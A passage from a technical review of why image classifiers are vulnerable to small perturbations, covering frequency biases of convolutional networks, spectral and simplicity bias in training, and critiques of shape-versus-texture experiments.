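| Largest pixel change (l∞) | 2.36 | 2.12 | 2.83 |

An attacker who may change each Fourier coordinate by 2.5 can move (3, 1) to (0.5, −1.5), where the fully connected score is 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. The convolutional score there is still 0.17, because the change in contrast has no effect on it. But under a limit on length, ignoring contrast is a disadvantage. The attacker can then spend the whole budget on brightness, and the network has no second signal to fall back on. (The three-layer network that ends at (0, 1) fails at a distance of 1 under either limit.)

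Neither architecture finds the most robust solution under the usual l∞ limit on pixel changes, but a different optimizer would. Faghri and colleagues show that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, makes a plain linear classifier as robust as possible to l∞ attacks. Sign gradient descent, which moves all weights by equal amounts, does the same for l1 attacks. The training method can therefore matter as much as the architecture, even for linear models.

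Experiments tested the theory on random data with 100 input features and up to 32 times fewer examples than features. The two-layer convolutional network slowly approached the best robustness to Fourier attacks but was still slightly short of it after 10,000 steps. The guarantee covers only the training images, since the proof assumes nothing about where new images come from.

Faghri and colleagues also built the Fourier attack for real networks. Each step gives every Fourier coefficient of the perturbation the size ε and takes its phase from the gradient. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the attack worked at 8/255, but it needed 50/255 when restricted to low frequencies. At 20/255, the unrestricted attack reduced the accuracy of nearly all the leading published defences of the time to close to zero. These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the best robustness the data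 allow, however small. But they don't confirm the theorem for deep networks, because the comparison included no fully connected networks.

### Do small filters favour high frequencies?

The theorem doesn't determine whether the frequencies that a convolutional network keeps are high or low. If the two classes had been at ±(1, 3), the network would have kept contrast and dropped brightness. The theorem also requires filters as wide as the image, while most real filters cover only a few pixels.

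Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that small filters push a network towards high frequencies. They start from the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, by which a filter confined to a few pixels can't also be confined to a few frequencies. For a filter w, a set S of pixels and a set Ω of frequencies,

‖w outside S‖ + ‖ŵ outside Ω‖ ≥ C · ‖w‖,

where C depends only on S and Ω. If w lies entirely within S, some of its energy must fall outside Ω. Taking Ω to be the low frequencies, they conclude that smaller filters have more energy at high ones.

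But Ω could just as well be the high frequencies, and the same inequality would then force energy into the low ones. The inequality shows that energy spreads out, not that it moves to higher frequencies. For example, the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally narrow, but the first removes the highest frequency and the second removes the average. The argument works better as a comparison with a full-width filter. If the data would lead that filter to keep only low frequencies, a narrow one must also keep some higher ones.

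In extending the result from single filters to several layers, the proof wrongly assumes that the low-frequency share of the combined filter is at most the product of the layers' shares, where a share is the length of the low-frequency part divided by the total length. Take two layers that each have strength 2 at a low frequency and 1 at a high one. Each has a low-frequency share of 0.89, so the product is 0.80. But the combined filter has strengths 4 and 1, a share of 0.97, because stacking filters with the same frequency bias strengthens that bias. The proof also leaves out the final fully connected layer, which can boost or weaken any frequency that the filters let through.

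Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, worked out the cost of β for two-layer networks with filters of any width. For a filter of width K and an image with D pixels in a row:

- at K = 1 the cost is 2√D · ‖β‖₂, so the network has the same preference as a fully connected one;
- at K = D it is 2‖β̂‖₁, as before;
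- in between, it moves gradually from one to the other.

For K = 2, the squared cost is proportional to the smallest value, over all α between −1 and 1, of

Σ |β̂[d]|² / (1 + α cos(2πd/D)).

The cosine is 1 at zero frequency and −1 at the highest, so the penalty is smaller for low frequencies when α is positive and for high frequencies when α is negative. Which frequencies are penalized less therefore depends on the data.

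With a single training image x, the solution has β̂[d] proportional to x̂[d] · (1 + α cos(2πd/D)). α approaches 1 if neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, as they are in photographs, and −1 if they tend to have opposite signs. A fully connected network gives β̂ proportional to x̂, and a full-width filter keeps only the strongest frequency, usually a very low one. On a photograph, the two-pixel filter therefore uses higher frequencies than the full-width filter but lower ones than the fully connected network, which supports only half of what Ortega Caro and colleagues propose.

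Jagadeesan and colleagues also proved that when the input has one channel, as in greyscale images, the number of filters doesn't affect the smallest sum of squared weights needed to express a given linear classifier. In a small test with ReLU networks on handwritten zeros and ones, the sum of squared weights after training was about 10.6 for 1 × 1 filters, 4.9 for 3 × 3 and 3.9 for 8 × 8. Using eight filters instead of one hardly changed the sum. For colour images the number of filters can matter, because a network with too few filters can't express every linear classifier.

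### Experiments with filter width

Ortega Caro and colleagues' experiments support their claim better than the proof does. They trained small linear and nonlinear networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the Fourier coefficients of the learned weights. For the linear networks with one hidden layer, the l1 norm of these coefficients was 1,598 with full-width filters, 2,232 with full connections and 2,623 with small filters, while the l2 norms were similar. Full-width filters therefore make the weights sparse in frequency, as the theorem predicts, but small filters remove this sparsity.

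*Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, varied the filter width from 3 to 32 pixels on greyscale CIFAR-10. Networks with wider filters had less weight energy at high frequencies, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one. Small filters also gave higher-frequency weights and perturbations than full-width ones on photographs of house numbers, but not on simple pictures of clothing. Among pretrained ImageNet networks, the purely convolutional ones had the highest-frequency perturbations, which fits the pattern.

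In another test, they planted a faint pattern for each class in one frequency band of all training and test images. Every network learned to use a low-frequency pattern and reached 100% accuracy. The results for the other bands were very different. These are the accuracies of linear networks with three hidden layers:

| Filters | No pattern | Medium frequencies | High frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
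| Full width | 40.1% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small | 42.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small, separate weights at each position | 42.2% | 47.4% | 54.7% |

The last row is hard to explain with the uncertainty principle. Those filters are just as small, so the principle applies to them equally, but the network made little use of the high-frequency pattern. Caro and colleagues point out that sharing weights across positions seems essential, but the inequality for single filters does not involve sharing.

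These experiments also probably do not test the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues. The linear networks reached only about 41% test accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10, and with 50,000 training images of 3,072 inputs each, the data are almost certainly not linearly separable. In that case, the loss has a minimum at finite weights, and every architecture that can express all linear functions has the same classifier at that minimum. The networks differed because training stopped before they reached it, so the results reflect which frequencies each architecture learns quickly more than the classifier it would eventually reach.

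Lower-frequency perturbations did not mean greater robustness, as was also the case for the ViTs in the same study. PGD at 8/255 fooled all the small networks, linear and nonlinear, on every test image.

### What fails in nonlinear networks

The first part of the argument also holds for some nonlinear networks. Later work cited by Jagadeesan and colleagues shows that training still tends towards small weights for a given lowest score if doubling all the weights multiplies the output by a fixed factor, as it does in a plain ReLU network without added constants. Skip connections and added constants generally break this scaling, and most modern networks have both.

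The translation into frequencies fails even in plain ReLU networks. A ReLU network has no single β, because the weighted sum it applies changes from image to image. ReLU also acts on each position separately and mixes frequencies, so the layers' coefficients no longer simply multiply. A small sum of squared weights still limits what the network can compute, but nobody has a general formula that turns it into a norm on frequencies.

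Ortega Caro and colleagues found signs of a similar bias in nonlinear networks. When they planted patterns in a random tenth of all frequencies, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 54.9% in a fully connected ReLU network, from 52.4% to 87.2% with full-width filters, and from 56.7% to 97.8% with small filters. Sparsity can't fully explain this, because small filters gained the most even though they had the least sparse weights in the linear case.

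The dual-norm result fails for a different reason. For a linear score, the effect of a perturbation is the same at every image, and doubling the perturbation doubles it. Faghri and colleagues show that a nonlinear network f has a similar formula only if it is linear within the whole budget around each training image. The distance to failure is then

y f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖∗,

with a different gradient ∇f(x) for each image. If the network curves within that distance, the gradient can be nearly zero at the image while an adversarial example lies close by. The formula would then greatly overstate its robustness.

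Exact results for nonlinear networks are still rare, and they conflict on whether the bias of training helps. Basile and colleagues cite one study in which this bias improves accuracy on new data but harms robustness, and another in which a shallow network ends up both accurate and robust.

The vulnerability may not require training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial perturbations of norm around ‖x‖/√d, where x is the input and d is its number of values, and that a single gradient step can find them. For a 224×224 colour image, that would be roughly 0.3% of the image's norm if the constant in the bound is close to 1.

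## The order in which networks learn frequencies

The theorems about linear networks describe what training converges to if it runs forever. Real training stops much earlier, so what a network relies on also depends on what it learns first. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* that ReLU networks learn slowly varying functions before quickly varying ones. This spectral bias is different from a preference for low image frequencies, which could explain many of the results above. A function can vary slowly with its input even if it depends only on the image's high frequencies.

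### Sine waves and noisy labels

In the simplest experiment, the network has a single input z between 0 and 1, and the target is a sum of ten sine waves,

g(z) = Σ Aᵢ sin(2πkᵢz + φᵢ),

with k = 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles. Rahaman and colleagues fitted a six-layer ReLU network with 256 units per layer to 200 evenly spaced points. It learned the wave with 5 cycles first and then worked upwards. The order stayed the same when they made the fastest wave ten times as strong as the slowest. Squared error grows with the square of the amplitude, so the network learned the slow wave first even though the fast one contributed a hundred times as much to the loss.

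Networks learn slow waves before fast ones partly because fast waves are steeper. A wave with k cycles and amplitude A has a maximum slope of 2πkA, which is 31 for 5 cycles and 314 for 50 when A is 1. A network can only be that steep if its weights are large enough, and training enlarges them gradually. The measured weights grew as the network fitted faster waves. Small random changes to the trained weights also damaged the network's fit to fast waves much more than its fit to slow ones.

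The next experiments used two classes of MNIST digits. Rahaman and colleagues added a wave β sin(k‖x‖) to each training label, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector, and then compared the network's outputs on other digits with the clean labels. When k was low, the network fitted the noise along with the digits, and a larger β did more harm. When k was high, the validation loss dipped early in training and rose again as the network began to fit the noise. The lowest point of the dip hardly depended on β, so stopping there would avoid most of the damage. (This noise is in the labels, so the experiment says nothing directly about noisy images.)

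### Why some errors shrink faster

The usual explanation follows the errors on the training inputs. A gradient step that corrects the output at one input also moves the output at others, because they share weights. Let K(i, j) be the amount by which a correction at input j moves the output at input i. In a very wide network K hardly changes during training, and it is called the neural tangent kernel. With squared error, the list of errors r then follows

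dr/dt = −K r.

An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K only rescales, by a factor λ. The error along each eigenvector shrinks independently of the rest:

r(t) = r(0) · e^(−λt).

With λ = 1, 0.7% of the error remains at t = 5. With λ = 0.01, 95% remains at t = 5, and the error doesn't fall to 0.7% until t = 500. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (Dolean, 2026) derives the same decay for networks of any width whose hidden layer stays fixed.

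An example with four inputs evenly spaced around a circle shows why slowly varying patterns have large eigenvalues. Suppose that correcting the output at one input by 1 also moves the outputs at its two neighbours by 0.5 and the output at the opposite input by 0.2.

| Errors around the circle | λ | Error left at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 1% |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.2 | 67% |

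When all the errors are equal, each correction helps the others. When they alternate, each correction undoes part of its neighbours' work.

The three patterns are Fourier waves. *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) explains that a kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs acts as a filter, multiplying each wave by its own constant. When the inputs are evenly spread, the eigenvectors are therefore waves. Photographs are not evenly spread, and real networks have finite width, so K changes as they learn features. The kernel account can therefore guide expectations about image classifiers, but it doesn't prove them.

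### A checkerboard and a flipping label

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, use a formula that contains both kinds of frequency:

S(x) = α(1 + sin(2πf · ⟨x, V⟩)).

Here V is a pattern the size of an image, and ⟨x, V⟩ measures how much of that pattern the image x contains. The image frequency is a property of V, the function frequency is f, and one can choose them independently.

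Suppose a network's score is ⟨x, V⟩, where V is a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide. This linear readout uses the highest possible image frequency. But the score rises linearly with the strength of the checkerboard in the image, so its function frequency is about as low as a non-constant function's can be.

Suppose an image's label depends only on its mean brightness. Images with a mean between 0% and 5% of the range belong to class A, those between 5% and 10% to class B, those between 10% and 15% to class A again, and so on. Mean brightness is the image's zero-frequency component, so blurring does not remove it. But the label flips 19 times as the mean rises from black to white, so a network that labels these images correctly has to compute a function that changes rapidly with brightness.

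If images varied equally along both patterns, spectral bias would make a network learn the checkerboard readout long before the brightness label. Its bias toward low function frequencies would lead it to use the highest image frequency. The linear networks of Caro and colleagues are a real example. They can compute only linear readouts, and those with small filters still learned a faint high-frequency pattern planted in the images.

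A slowly varying function is not necessarily robust, either. If the checkerboard pattern is faint, an attacker can reverse it with a small perturbation, which also reverses the sign of the linear readout.

### The main directions of the data

Photographs do not vary equally along all patterns. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues note that the typical amplitude of a wave in a natural image is inversely proportional to its image frequency. In a linear model this is enough to produce a bias towards low image frequencies. Write the score as Σ wₖaₖ, where aₖ is the strength of pattern k in the image, and assume that these strengths are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance sₖ². Under squared error, the error in each weight then decays as

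e^(−sₖ²t).

A wave with 20 cycles has a tenth of the amplitude of one with 2 cycles, so it has a hundredth of the variance and the model learns its weight a hundred times more slowly. These are the rates of 1 and 0.01 from the example above. The preference comes from the data, because rescaling the images to give every wave the same variance would remove the difference in learning speed without changing how slowly the functions vary. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) cites a similar result for linear diffusion models, which learn the directions with the largest variance first.

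Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, turn this into a general argument. They hold that spectral bias is really a bias towards the principal modes of the dataset, the directions along which its examples differ most. In their toy case, each input is one number, and a layer of random sine functions transforms it before the main network receives it. The frequencies of these sines have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The rate at which the network learns a wave of frequency ω is then proportional to

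exp(−(ω − μ)² / 2σ²) + exp(−(ω + μ)² / 2σ²).

With μ = 0, the network learns the lowest frequencies first, as usual. With μ = 6 and σ = 2, it learns a wave of frequency 6 about 45 times as fast as it learns a constant.

The derivation covers fully connected networks in the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth, with activations such as sine or tanh and a carefully chosen initialization. It does not cover ReLU or convolutional networks. It also conflicts less with the older account than it seems to. The main network receives sines of the original number as its input, and a wave of frequency 6 in that number is close to a weighted sum of the sines around that frequency, so the wave is a nearly linear function of the network's input. Rahaman and colleagues similarly found that high frequencies get easier to learn when the data lie on a more complicated manifold. A function's frequency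 depends on the coordinates used to measure it. Among functions that vary slowly in the network's own input, the variance of the data seems to determine the order in which the network learns them.

Variance explains only part of what networks learn from images. In image patches whose statistics are the same at every position, Fourier amplitudes determine how pairs of pixels vary together, while phases encode edges and other structure involving more than two pixels. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a two-layer network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on patches with phases swapped between the classes. Early in training the swap made little difference, so the network was using only the amplitudes. Later its performance on the swapped patches deteriorated because it had begun to use phase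 as well. This order, amplitude before phase, doesn't depend on which image frequencies carry the information.

Phase is hard to learn on its own. Ricci and colleagues proved that if every wave has the same variance, a single artificial neuron needs more than about N³ examples to detect a signal in the phases of N-pixel inputs. For a 16 × 16 patch, N³ is about 17 million. If the variance falls with frequency as it does in photographs, the number of examples needed can grow almost in proportion to N. Strong low frequencies can therefore speed up the learning of edges, even when their amplitudes carry no information about the class.

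### Measurements on image classifiers

Computing the full Fourier transform of a function with 3,072 inputs is infeasible, so Fridovich-Keil and colleagues extended the noisy-label method to CIFAR-10. For each training image, they took a share of the label away from the correct class and spread it evenly over all ten classes, varying the share as a wave in the length of the image vector. Modern convolutional networks fitted low-frequency waves almost immediately but did not fit the highest-frequency ones within 250 epochs. Within two families of networks, the wider ones fitted a wave of a given frequency more readily, so width reduces spectral bias.

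A second method, which needs no retraining, blends one test image into another in small steps, usually 50 to 100, and measures how quickly the class probabilities vary along the way. As training on CIFAR-10 went on, the outputs varied more quickly between images of different classes and more slowly between images of the same class. The gap between these two rates was larger in more accurate networks. A classifier can therefore become smoother in one region while it becomes sharper in another, so "low frequencies first, then high ones" is too simple a description of how it learns.

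The gap also widened during training on ImageNet. Variation within classes fell in ResNets but sometimes rose in CoAtNets, which combine convolution with attention. These measurements used blends of two photographs, which are unusual inputs, so they may not describe the network's behaviour around real photographs well.

In the most relevant test, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues kept the function frequency fixed and varied the image frequency by making the label noise oscillate along one diagonal wave pattern at a time. A convolutional network fitted the noise most readily when the pattern had a low, but not zero, image frequency. Since the function frequency stayed the same, a bias towards low function frequencies can't explain this on its own. They suggest three possible causes, without choosing between them: training images lie more densely along those directions, high-frequency patterns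 have small amplitudes, or convolution itself biases the network towards low frequencies. Repeating the test with a fully connected network, or on images with equal variance at all frequencies, would separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

A network's bias toward certain frequencies during training also doesn't determine which frequencies it uses once trained. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reviews experiments in which high image frequencies were more informative than low ones on CIFAR-10.

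### Activations and gates

The strength of spectral bias depends on the spread of the eigenvalues, which architecture can change a great deal. Dolean studied shallow networks with one input and fixed ReLU units. According to an earlier result, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest in these networks grows with the fourth power of the number of units, so doubling the units makes the ratio 16 times larger. Each unit has the form max(0, x − s) and is active everywhere to the right of s, so the units overlap heavily and neighbouring ones are nearly identical.

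Dolean multiplied each unit by a tent-shaped gate that confines it to a small part of the input range. At equal model size, the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates fell from 190,000 to 4.5. The improvement persisted when the hidden layer was also trained. But with a loss that compares slopes instead of values, as in some methods for solving physical equations, gating reversed the order in which frequencies were learned and left a large spread in their learning rates. The slope of a wave is proportional to its frequency, so this loss penalizes high-frequency errors more. The order in which a network learns frequencies therefore depends on the loss as well as the architecture. These experiments used one-dimensional problems, and it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to images.

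The evidence on how activation functions affect spectral bias is contradictory. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) states that ReLU weakens the bias compared with smooth activations, because its kinks help a network represent functions that aren't smooth. Dolean summarizes a 2022 study in which smoothed versions of ReLU reduced the bias. That study kept the hidden units fixed, which may explain the disagreement. Spectral bias is not yet a good explanation for the nine points of robust accuracy that ResNet-50 gained when GELU replaced ReLU.

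Another design, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, learns the shape of its activation functions. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports that these networks learn rapidly varying functions more evenly than ordinary networks do, but can be harder to train stably. Very fine detail in their activation functions may also make the networks more sensitive to noise.

### Transformers and parities

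For transformers, some researchers replace function frequency with sensitivity, which is how often the output changes when a random part of the input changes. *Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva et al., 2024) found that transformers had lower sensitivity than convolutional and fully connected networks on vision and language tasks, and that lower sensitivity was associated with better robustness. Sensitivity is a property of the whole trained network, unlike the smoothing that attention may perform on patterns across patches.

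The most sensitive function of a string of bits is its parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even, because flipping any bit changes the result. Belis and colleagues explain that parities of binary inputs correspond to waves, and the number of bits in a parity corresponds to its frequency.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers and multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks) on parities of an unknown half of the bits in a string, which could be any of 252 subsets for 10 bits or 184,756 for 20. Wrong labels affected the transformers less than the perceptrons. But the transformers did poorly on long parities even with plenty of data, while the perceptrons improved steadily as the data grew. With a fixed number of training steps, more data sometimes made the transformers worse, because training ended before they had fitted the training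 set.

This fits the idea that transformers prefer less sensitive functions, but the comparison is poorly controlled. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the perceptron. It also trained with a lower learning rate and with weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units), while the perceptron had neither form of regularization. Regularization could explain much of the transformer's tolerance to wrong labels. Paren also cites a proof that a single attention head can find the relevant bits efficiently, while a perceptron of equal size can't. The transformers' difficulty with long parities may therefore come more from training than from attention itself.

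### Digits joined to photographs

A network that learns the easy part of a task first may never learn the rest. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) introduced the usual test for this, MNIST-CIFAR, in which each image joins a digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph and either half is enough to identify the class. Pinto and colleagues ran a version of this test.

The original study tested MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on three pairings of digits and objects. It measured the AUC, the probability that a random image from one class scores higher than a random image from the other. The AUC stayed at 1.0 when the photographs were random, so the networks had relied on the digits alone. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated the test with cars and trucks and found an accuracy of about 99.9% with random photographs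 and 48% with random digits.

Simplicity bias is a broader idea than spectral bias, and "simple" has no agreed definition, though the mechanism is clearer. With the common loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin by which the score favours the correct class, each image's contribution to the gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m). Suppose each image pairs a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and either one identifies the class. Once the digit alone gives a margin of 5, the scaling factor is down to 0.7% of its maximum, and the network learns little more from the photographs. It then relies on the digit, so a perturbation that changes the digit causes a misclassification even if the photograph is untouched.

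In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict when networks will move on to the harder feature. They treat learning as compression, in which a more complex rule takes more bits to describe but may reduce the bits needed to encode the labels. If the digit predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, correcting its mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per image. A rule for the photographs that is always right but takes 10,000 more bits to describe therefore gives a shorter total description after about 35,000 images. If the digit is always right, the more complex rule never shortens the total, however many images there are.

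The standard test is therefore an extreme case, and in milder versions networks benefit from learning both the digit and the photograph. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) used digits that matched the label 95% of the time. On test images where the digit and photograph often disagreed, the optimizer Adam did better than SGD, which the paper attributes to richer features.

It's less clear whether a network that ignores the photograph still represents it internally. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, ran the standard test on a four-layer perceptron. After each round of training, Yunis took the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix and trained a new network that could not use them. In the early rounds, swapping the digits made nearly every answer wrong. After many rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors on more than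 60% of images, so the later networks depended on the cars and trucks.

Yunis then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell cars from trucks using the hidden layers of five networks at once. Its accuracy was 65% for networks from early rounds and 69% for networks from late rounds, compared with 50% by chance. The early networks therefore retained some information about the ignored half of the image, but only a little, and Yunis warns that both figures are probably too high because the probe is so large. Most of the early networks had probably also lost some of their digit directions already, so they were not ordinary networks. The result also doesn't show that training had produced a feature for vehicles, since even random weights pass some information about the photograph to later layers. An untrained network would be the natural comparison.

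*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports contrary evidence. In its ten-class version of the test, training for longer did not make the network use the photographs. The results suggest that learning the digits can even erase the network's initial random features.

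## Shape, texture and human judgement

In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit and the photograph indicate the same class during training. Shape and texture usually do too, because a photographed cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether observers rely on shape or texture by making images in which the two indicate different classes.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing texture altogether. People recognized black silhouettes and line drawings much better than convolutional networks did, but the networks had never trained on such pictures, so they might have failed only because the pictures were unfamiliar. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs. To make them, the researchers took 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, all of which four networks classified correctly, and combined them by style transfer,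 which repaints one picture in the local patterns of another. This gave 1,280 images from 16 broad classes. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

The score, called shape bias, ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Shape bias was 95.9% in people, 42.9% in AlexNet, 31.2% in GoogLeNet, 22.1% in ResNet-50 and 17.2% in VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. People still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore the shape and name the texture.

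Convolutional networks can learn to prefer shape over texture. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture does not help identify the object, had a shape bias of 81%. But its corruption error on ImageNet-C was 77.3, slightly worse than the 76.7 of the same network trained on ordinary images. It did better under noise and worse under most kinds of blur, and its accuracy on clean images was 16 points lower. Training on ordinary and stylized images together lowered the corruption error to 69.3. A strong shape bias is therefore not enough to make a network robust to corruptions, and some of the benefit of stylized images may come from more varied training data.

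More ordinary changes to training also increase shape bias. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, noted that the usual random cropping can keep as little as 8% of a photograph, which often cuts off the object's outline. They trained ResNet-50 for three times as long, with larger crops, colour distortion, blur and noise. Its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, but its clean accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Changing the architecture or training objective had much smaller effects, and self-attention networks had about the same bias as convolutional ones.

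### Criticisms of the test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three criticisms of the cue-conflict images and the way people responded to them:

1. The textures also contain colour and pieces of shape. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures of many copies of the object, so a "bottle texture" is full of bottle outlines.
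2. The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives the texture class more of the image.
3. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

Independent evidence supports the second criticism. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that shape bias rose in every network tested as the background texture faded. Geirhos and colleagues had also found a weaker texture bias in a control experiment with textured silhouettes on a white background.

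The third criticism is harder to assess. The control with instructions to name the texture doesn't address it, because its participants saw the same icons. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images. They got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. If people recognized shape and texture independently and had no preference when they recognized both, these figures would give a shape bias of about 71%. Unclear textures can explain part of the human score of 95.9%, but probably not all of it.

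Kim and colleagues also object to the shape-bias score, because a network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%. For example, twelve adversarially trained ResNet-50s had a higher shape bias than an ordinary one on the cue-conflict images, but Kim and colleagues found that they were no better at recognizing outlines without texture or textures without outlines. Their higher shape bias therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they use shape more.

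An ordinary ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these cleaner images and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images, but the two numbers measure different things. Each cleaner image shows only one cue, either a shape from one of ten classes (such as clocks) or a texture from one of ten others (such as strawberries). The 0.49 therefore means that the network recognizes shapes and textures about equally well, but it doesn't show which the network would favor when the two conflict.

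### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue from ordinary photographs, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy was left. Cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts global shape, the overall arrangement of the object. A 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up local shape, such as a wheel or an ear. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly spares strong edges, reduces texture.

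Twenty people took the test. Each saw only one version of any image, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from a list of written class names instead of icons. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained:

| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
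| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT-B | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT-B | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin-B | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

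This is consistent with the cue-conflict result, because the older test measures which cue wins when the two disagree, while the newer one measures which cue the network needs. Suppose a network's score for a class gets 3 points from shape and 5 from texture, and 2 points are enough for a correct answer. In a conflict, texture always wins by 5 to 3, so the shape bias is zero. But the network still answers correctly when either cue is missing.

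### Problems with the newer test

The choice of images favours ResNet-50. For most of the 16 classes, Burgert and colleagues took the 50 validation images on which a ResNet-50 was most confident, and they added some by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens. The basic ResNet-50 therefore had the highest accuracy of the twelve networks on the unaltered images (95.4%). A network that is very confident about an image can still classify it correctly after some of the evidence is removed, so these images may make the loss of texture look less harmful than it usually is.

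A check on all 1,000 ImageNet classes supports this suspicion. On average, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing local shape still did more harm in 88% of the classes, but the loss from removing texture was almost twice as large as before (38% against 20%). The task was also harder, because the network had to tell dog breeds apart rather than just recognize a dog.

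Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied thin strips along the seams of each shuffled image onto the intact original. This table also gives the percentage of accuracy that remained:

| Network | 4 × 4, seams only | 4 × 4, shuffled | 8 × 8, seams only | 8 × 8, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80.9 | 54.8 | 54.0 | 6.9 |
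| ResNet-50, modern training | 87.0 | 83.7 | 55.4 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95.7 | 85.9 | 91.1 | 34.7 |

On the 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone accounted for 46 of the 93 points that the basic ResNet-50 lost to shuffling. That may slightly overstate the effect of the new edges, since the strips also interrupt real outlines. Burgert and colleagues are right that seams don't explain the whole loss, but the seams do explain much of it, so 28% is not a clean measure of dependence on local shape. The 6 × 6 grid used in the comparison with people had no such control.

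The seams also affect the comparison between networks. ConvNeXtV2 and the modern ResNet-50 look equally vulnerable to 8 × 8 shuffling, but seams alone barely affect ConvNeXtV2 and reduce the ResNet's accuracy by almost half.

The scoring rule is a smaller problem. It counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the class a probability above 50%, which penalizes networks that are right but unsure. When Burgert and colleagues took the most probable class instead, accuracy without local shape rose to 36% for the basic ResNet-50, 67% for the modern one, and 75%, almost the human figure, for ConvNeXtV2. This second rule is slightly unfair to people, who could press a "not clear" button instead of guessing.

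The hardest problem is that Burgert and colleagues did not remove shape and texture to the same extent. By their measurements, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, while 6 × 6 shuffling left only 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both would therefore probably lose more accuracy from the shuffling.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described every image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and computed how well these separate the 16 classes:

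J = scatter between the class averages / scatter within the classes.

The damage done by an alteration is then

1 − J(altered) / J(clean),

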